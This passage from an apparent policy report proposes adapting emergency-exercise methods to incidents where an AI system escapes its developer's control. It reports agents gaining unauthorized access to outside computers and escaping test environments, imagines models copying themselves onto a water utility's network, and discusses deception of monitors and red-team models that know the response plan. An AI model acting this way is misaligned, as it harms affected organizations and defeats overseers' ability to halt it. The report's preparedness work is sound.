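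In December 2020, after the discovery that hackers had entered federal networks through software from the company SolarWinds, three agencies formed the kind of coordination group that the directive describes. This shows that the plan was more than a fantasy document, at least as a way of organizing agencies. However, it had not helped them detect the hackers, who had been inside some networks for months.

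### When such exercises built capability

Two series are too few to establish general rules, and both had strong federal support. But they suggest that some conditions matter more than whether a procedure exists at the start.

Specialists have to understand the hazard well enough to recognize a bad response. Physicists could tell the players in 2013 that their spacecraft would not be ready, and network engineers could judge whether closing a connection would stop an attack. Without such specialists, organizers can still use a workshop to list what nobody knows, but they should not rate the players' solutions.

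The organizers also have to treat failure as an acceptable result. If the 2013 planners had given the players an imaginary spacecraft and ended with a successful interception, FEMA might have concluded that it could leave the problem to NASA.

Someone with authority and money then has to take up each finding. Deflection had NASA's engineers and budget behind it. Fast reconnaissance had less support and was still a gap in 2024. Senior US officials at that exercise predicted that Congress would probably not pay for a reconnaissance mission until an impact was certain, although the cheapest option they discussed would cost an estimated $200 million to $400 million. No organization was clearly responsible for international disaster planning, which had no counterpart to the bodies that coordinate asteroid warnings and advise on space missions.

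It helps if the same people stay involved, though few city emergency offices could count on that. Lewis worked on the asteroid exercises in 2013 and was still their point of contact in 2024, so at least one person could remember what earlier participants had asked for.

Each exercise should also test something written or built since the last one. Cyber Storm III tested the interim plan, and the 2022 asteroid exercise tested the 2021 protocols.

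Finally, a new technology needs its own trials. The players in 2014 could discuss hitting an asteroid with six spacecraft but could not find out whether the method worked. DART provided the first evidence from a real asteroid. Participants in 2024 recommended more flights because one success is weak evidence of reliability.

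## An AI system outside its developer's control

Researchers do not yet agree on what counts as losing control of an AI system, so a planner has to choose a definition before writing a scenario. The asteroid exercises did not have this problem, because the players could agree on what an impact was.

### Three degrees of lost control

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and perhaps catastrophic results. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety group Apollo Research, compared this with other definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system would have to be and whether anyone could regain control. A bill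 in the US Senate would count a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
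- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The threshold between the first two is the level of economic damage that marks a national-level event in the Strategic National Risk Assessment. FEMA drew on that assessment to develop its core capabilities, so an emergency planner could use the scale without inventing a new threshold.

Exercises are most useful for bounded loss of control and for the hours when a deviation might turn into it. Nobody would be left to respond to strict loss of control, so a game could include it only as a losing outcome.

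The number of loss-of-control incidents also depends on the definition used. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Under the state's AI safety law, an incident is reportable as a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

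Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents involving models that escaped testing environments. These incidents were probably deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, since none is known to have caused damage at the national level.

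### What developers can do

OpenAI has published the most specific figure. Its November 9, 2026 post *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers the company's research computers, including those used for training and evaluation.

OpenAI also has a written procedure for critical safety incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which runs from detection and triage through investigation and response to external reporting. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from later in November, also covers incident response and disclosure. OpenAI therefore has an established response capability for stopping its own research jobs, with a procedure, working equipment and a clear owner.

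Other large developers should at least have a response procedure, because California requires them to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It is less clear when they would call for outside help. Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that companies' safety frameworks differed in their approaches to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and hold regular exercises on them.

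### What governments can do

Governments mostly receive information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, makes developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

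- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

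The fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours, which might be the police instead of Cal OES. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

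These terms are a poor fit for emergency response. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have happened already, and the 24-hour rule applies only to those four kinds. If a model copied itself to a hospital's computers but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have to report this only if it met the test for deception, even though a warning could help most at that stage.

No reports under SB 53 are publicly known, but the reports are confidential. In August 2026 a Cal OES deputy director told legislators that the best-known of that year's incidents "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Cal OES will publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027, which should at least show whether developers have filed any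 reports.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES accepts these summaries through the same online portal as the incident reports. The summaries may be more useful to planners because they could supply a scenario before anything has gone wrong.

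California law does not let the state stop a model. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that the state gain the power to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency, expand incident reporting, and require developers to prepare verified ways to shut down their models. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. But *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that new California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. Without that vote, the state might not have the shutdown power until 2028.

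*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover more of what happens before a model is released, including mandatory monitoring during training and evaluation. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An executive at another AI company said the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might be necessary.

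*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, but there is no comprehensive federal law on AI. If an AI system attacked computer networks, federal agencies would probably start from the national plan for major cyberattacks.

### Exercises since 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. Nonprofit groups and companies have held others.

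| Exercise | Players and length | Scenario | Published finding | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 specialists from governments and companies; four hours | A cybersecurity incident involving an AI system | Lessons for a playbook | A second tabletop |
| CISA, September 2024 | Specialists from government and companies; part of a day | Another cybersecurity incident involving AI | Lessons for the same playbook | The playbook, in January 2025 |
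| Center for AI Policy and Fairfax County, Virginia, January 2025 | Public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts; one day or less | AI threats to 911 and first responders | The threat is growing faster than preparedness | None announced |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Symposium participants, playing US agencies and foreign governments; one day or less | A possible loss of control at an AI company | Existing crisis response may not suit fast, ambiguous threats | Research on loss of control and human oversight |
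| AI companies, reported October 2026 | Senior executives; length not public | A catastrophic AI event and the backlash to it | None | None announced |

Only the April 2025 exercise was clearly about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players received incomplete intelligence about an incident at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference, and then a report that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this and that writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible.

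He may be right about a comprehensive plan, but even a modest one could help responders a lot. A hospital can use the same evacuation procedure in different emergencies, and a state could likewise contact a developer in the same way whether a model had escaped or a foreign government had stolen it.

The institute's published finding is too general to turn into a corrective action because it does not identify an agency that was slow or the decision that took too long. The follow-up research may be more specific.

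CISA's exercises produced a playbook on how companies and governments can voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The playbook is mainly for attacks by people, but a developer that needed to warn other companies about its own model could use many of the same contacts.

The Fairfax exercise dealt with threats that experts expected within 6 to 12 months. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes problems ranging from delayed responses to long shutdowns. The exercise was relevant to loss of control, though that was not its subject, because a county would need to keep answering 911 calls during such problems whatever their cause.

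News reports on the companies' rehearsals, which Axios revealed, differ in emphasis. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions scenarios of a "runaway AI" in its headline. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) describes the likely disaster as a cyberattack, and the passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026) is about a public and political revolt afterward. Rehearsing a congressional hearing does not give executives practice in stopping a model, though the companies may also run technical exercises and keep the results private.

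No government appears to have published the results of an exercise on loss of control over an AI system. This is a large gap, because in a real incident governments would have to warn the public and coordinate with companies they do not control.

### Two capability targets

The table below puts two parts of the response into FEMA's format for a capability target. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds fits the format well, though OpenAI does not call it a capability target.

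| Part | Halting the company's own job | Stopping copies on outside computers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical task | Stop the model's output | Find each copy and stop it |
| Impact | One job | Every copy, but nobody knows how many there are |
| Timeframe | 35 seconds from the decision to intervene | None that anyone could justify |
| Owner | The developer | Unclear |
| Procedure | Written | None that is public |
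| Evidence of success | Time-stamped records | Hard to obtain, because a search can miss a copy |

The first target has the same weakness as Central City's 15-minute alert, because its clock starts late. Suppose a model begins misbehaving at 2:00 a.m., a monitor raises an alert at 2:04, and the engineer on call reads it at 2:11 and spends nine minutes deciding what to do. The output stops 30 seconds later. The company has met its target, but the model has been misbehaving for more than 20 minutes. An exercise should therefore time detection and the decision as well as the halt. Practice is most likely to improve detection and the decision, because they involve people.

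No one is clearly responsible for the second target. The developer knows the model best but has no general right to enter other people's computers. Each computer's owner can disconnect it but may not know that a copy is there. Police need legal authority, and copies could be running in several countries. A state shutdown order would not help much, because the developer could not carry it out on machines it does not control.

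Models that anyone can download make the second target even harder. Somani and colleagues note that people can run and modify these models without being monitored. Investigators would have to distinguish an escaped copy from thousands that people were running legally.

In the best-known case of 2026, the company whose computers the agents had entered was the first to respond. KQED reports that it detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before the developer connected the intrusion to its own tests. The two companies' public statements came five days apart, according to Arnold and Llerena. A target for notifying affected companies would have been useful here, and would be easier to meet than a target for finding every copy of the system.

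Planners can also make part of the second target measurable. They could place 40 harmless marker programs on computers lent by volunteers, and give a joint team eight hours to find them and get the owners to remove them. Evaluators would know the true number, so they could measure the share the team found, such as 31 out of 40. Because marker programs don't move or hide, a poor result would be a clear warning, but a good one would be little evidence that the team could find a system that was trying to avoid the search.

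### Which of the seven types organizations can run now

| Type | Who could run it now | Useful subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Cal OES or a county, with speakers from AI companies | What developers must report, and what each agency can legally do | Players practice nothing |
| Workshop | Cal OES, with developers, cloud companies and utilities | A written procedure for warning affected organizations | Companies may withhold details |
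| Tabletop exercise | Any city, state or company | Keeping services running during an AI-caused outage | Players can assume that someone else will stop the model |
| Game | A research institute or federal agency, with technical specialists as umpires | Whether to disconnect systems, and when to tell the public | Nobody can be sure how the model would behave |
| Drill | A developer | Stopping a harmless test job at night | Covers only the company's own computers |
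| Functional exercise | A developer, Cal OES and one affected organization | Halting, notifying and coordinating | Exercise staff have to simulate any outside copies |
| Full-scale exercise | A city | The consequences, such as a failed 911 center | Nobody has a procedure for stopping outside copies at scale |

The workshop should probably come first, because several of the others need the document it would produce. That document could be two pages long, stating who phones whom, what evidence the caller gives, who can order a disconnection, and who tells the public.

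Cal OES could also hold its own drill. A developer would send a practice report through the portal at 2 a.m., and an evaluator would record when someone read it and whom they called. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the reports but sets no deadline.

A functional exercise could then combine the pieces. Suppose a developer, Cal OES and Central City's water utility ran one like this:

1. At 9:00 a simulated monitor reports that a test job is behaving strangely.
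2. At 9:20 the engineer on call orders a halt, and a real but harmless job stops within 35 seconds.
3. At 9:40 simulated records show that the job had reached the water utility's computers.
4. At 11:05, after calling a billing office and a press officer, the developer reaches someone at the utility who can act.
5. At 11:30 the utility tells its staff to run the pumps by hand.
6. At noon Cal OES learns what happened from the utility, because the developer still has 15 days to report, if it has to report at all.

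Evaluators could judge most of this without knowing how to stop a copy on an outside computer. The main finding would be that the developer took 85 minutes to find the right phone number, a kind of problem that exercises are good at revealing and organizations can fix cheaply. The evaluators would have to report that the exercise did not test whether anyone could remove the model from the utility's network, because readers could otherwise mistake a good result on the phone calls for an ability to regain control.

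### An opponent that may know the plan

Unlike a spill, an AI system might react to attempts to stop it. A fixed list of events would not capture those reactions, so the games and some functional exercises would need a red team.

People could play the AI system in the exercise, but they work at human speed and would probably make it think like a person. The organizers could instead have a capable model play it on isolated computers. This would create a small version of the hazard, so before starting they would need a reliable way to stop the model. A model told to act like an escaped system may also behave differently from one that has escaped.

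The department's 2005 draft on red teams limited them to public information. The right limit for an AI system is harder to choose, because a model that works inside a company might have read the company's response plan, and developers might train later models on after-action reports that are online. In at least one version of the scenario, planners should assume that the system knows the plan. They could also publish findings about people and organizations while restricting technical details.

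Speed is also a problem. Central City's dispatcher took three minutes to phone the duty officer, and a model could do a great deal in that time. Decisions that would take too long during an incident have to be made in advance, as when Central City let its duty officer send a first warning before anyone had identified the chemical. A developer could similarly let the on-call engineer stop any job without asking a manager. An exercise would show whether engineers used this authority at 2 a.m. or called the manager anyway, perhaps because a false alarm would interrupt an expensive training run.

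### Secrecy, and who would fix what

Confidentiality rules could keep findings from the people who need them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Cal OES may share these reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include cities or counties. According to Counsel Stack, the annual summaries must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each of these limits has good reasons behind it, but Central City's emergency manager might never learn that a developer had reported a problem relevant to the city's water supply.

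The attorney general's lawsuit alleges, in part, that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI has replied that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers agreed that the independent report would not examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The report could still be accurate about the models, but an after-action review with those limits would miss many of the causes that FEMA asks evaluators to look for.

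In the water utility example, most corrective actions would have an obvious owner. The developer could compile a list of emergency contacts, the utility could name someone to answer the phone, and Cal OES could write a procedure for its night staff. Changing the 15-day limit would be up to the Legislature. SB 53 preempts new local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, so Central City could not order a developer to call sooner.

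No organization would yet be responsible for finding copies of the system on outside computers. Cal OES could be assigned a first step, such as reporting within 90 days on which organizations have the legal authority and technical skill to help. It could not handle the whole problem, and an improvement plan that made it responsible for doing so would only hide the gap. The asteroid exercises had a similar gap until the White House convened a working group.

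### HSEEP or a different method

The main argument for adapting HSEEP is that if an AI system were outside its developer's control, people would still have to notify affected organizations, keep hospitals and water systems running, and give the public consistent advice. Emergency managers already practice these tasks with HSEEP and can add capabilities of their own. Cal OES uses HSEEP and receives the SB 53 reports, so it could start adapting the method without creating a new institution. HSEEP would also give developers and governments a common form for recording who will fix what, which none of the published AI exercises seems to have produced.

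The case for using a method other than exercises is stronger when the task is stopping the model. A developer can test a halt system far more often than an emergency service can hold an exercise. If 300 tests produced no failures, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1%, provided the tests resembled real incidents. At the same level of confidence, a single successful annual drill rules out only failure rates above 95%. The condition that tests resemble real incidents matters because a system that resisted being halted would not resemble a harmless test job.

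One alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers prepare a safety case before the danger arises, while an exercise mostly prepares people to respond after prevention fails. A safety case also requires the developer to state what evidence would show that its safeguards work. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, since each new level of capability makes models harder to analyze, and a safety case would not give outside organizations, such as water utilities, the contacts they need in an emergency.

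It is probably best to use engineering tests for the halt system and HSEEP for everything that depends on several organizations. The two can share data. If a developer's tests showed that its monitors took a median of 12 minutes to detect a problem, the planners of a functional exercise or the umpire of a game could use that delay instead of guessing. The exercise might then show that 12 minutes was too long for the utility, which would give the developer's engineers a shorter detection time to aim for.
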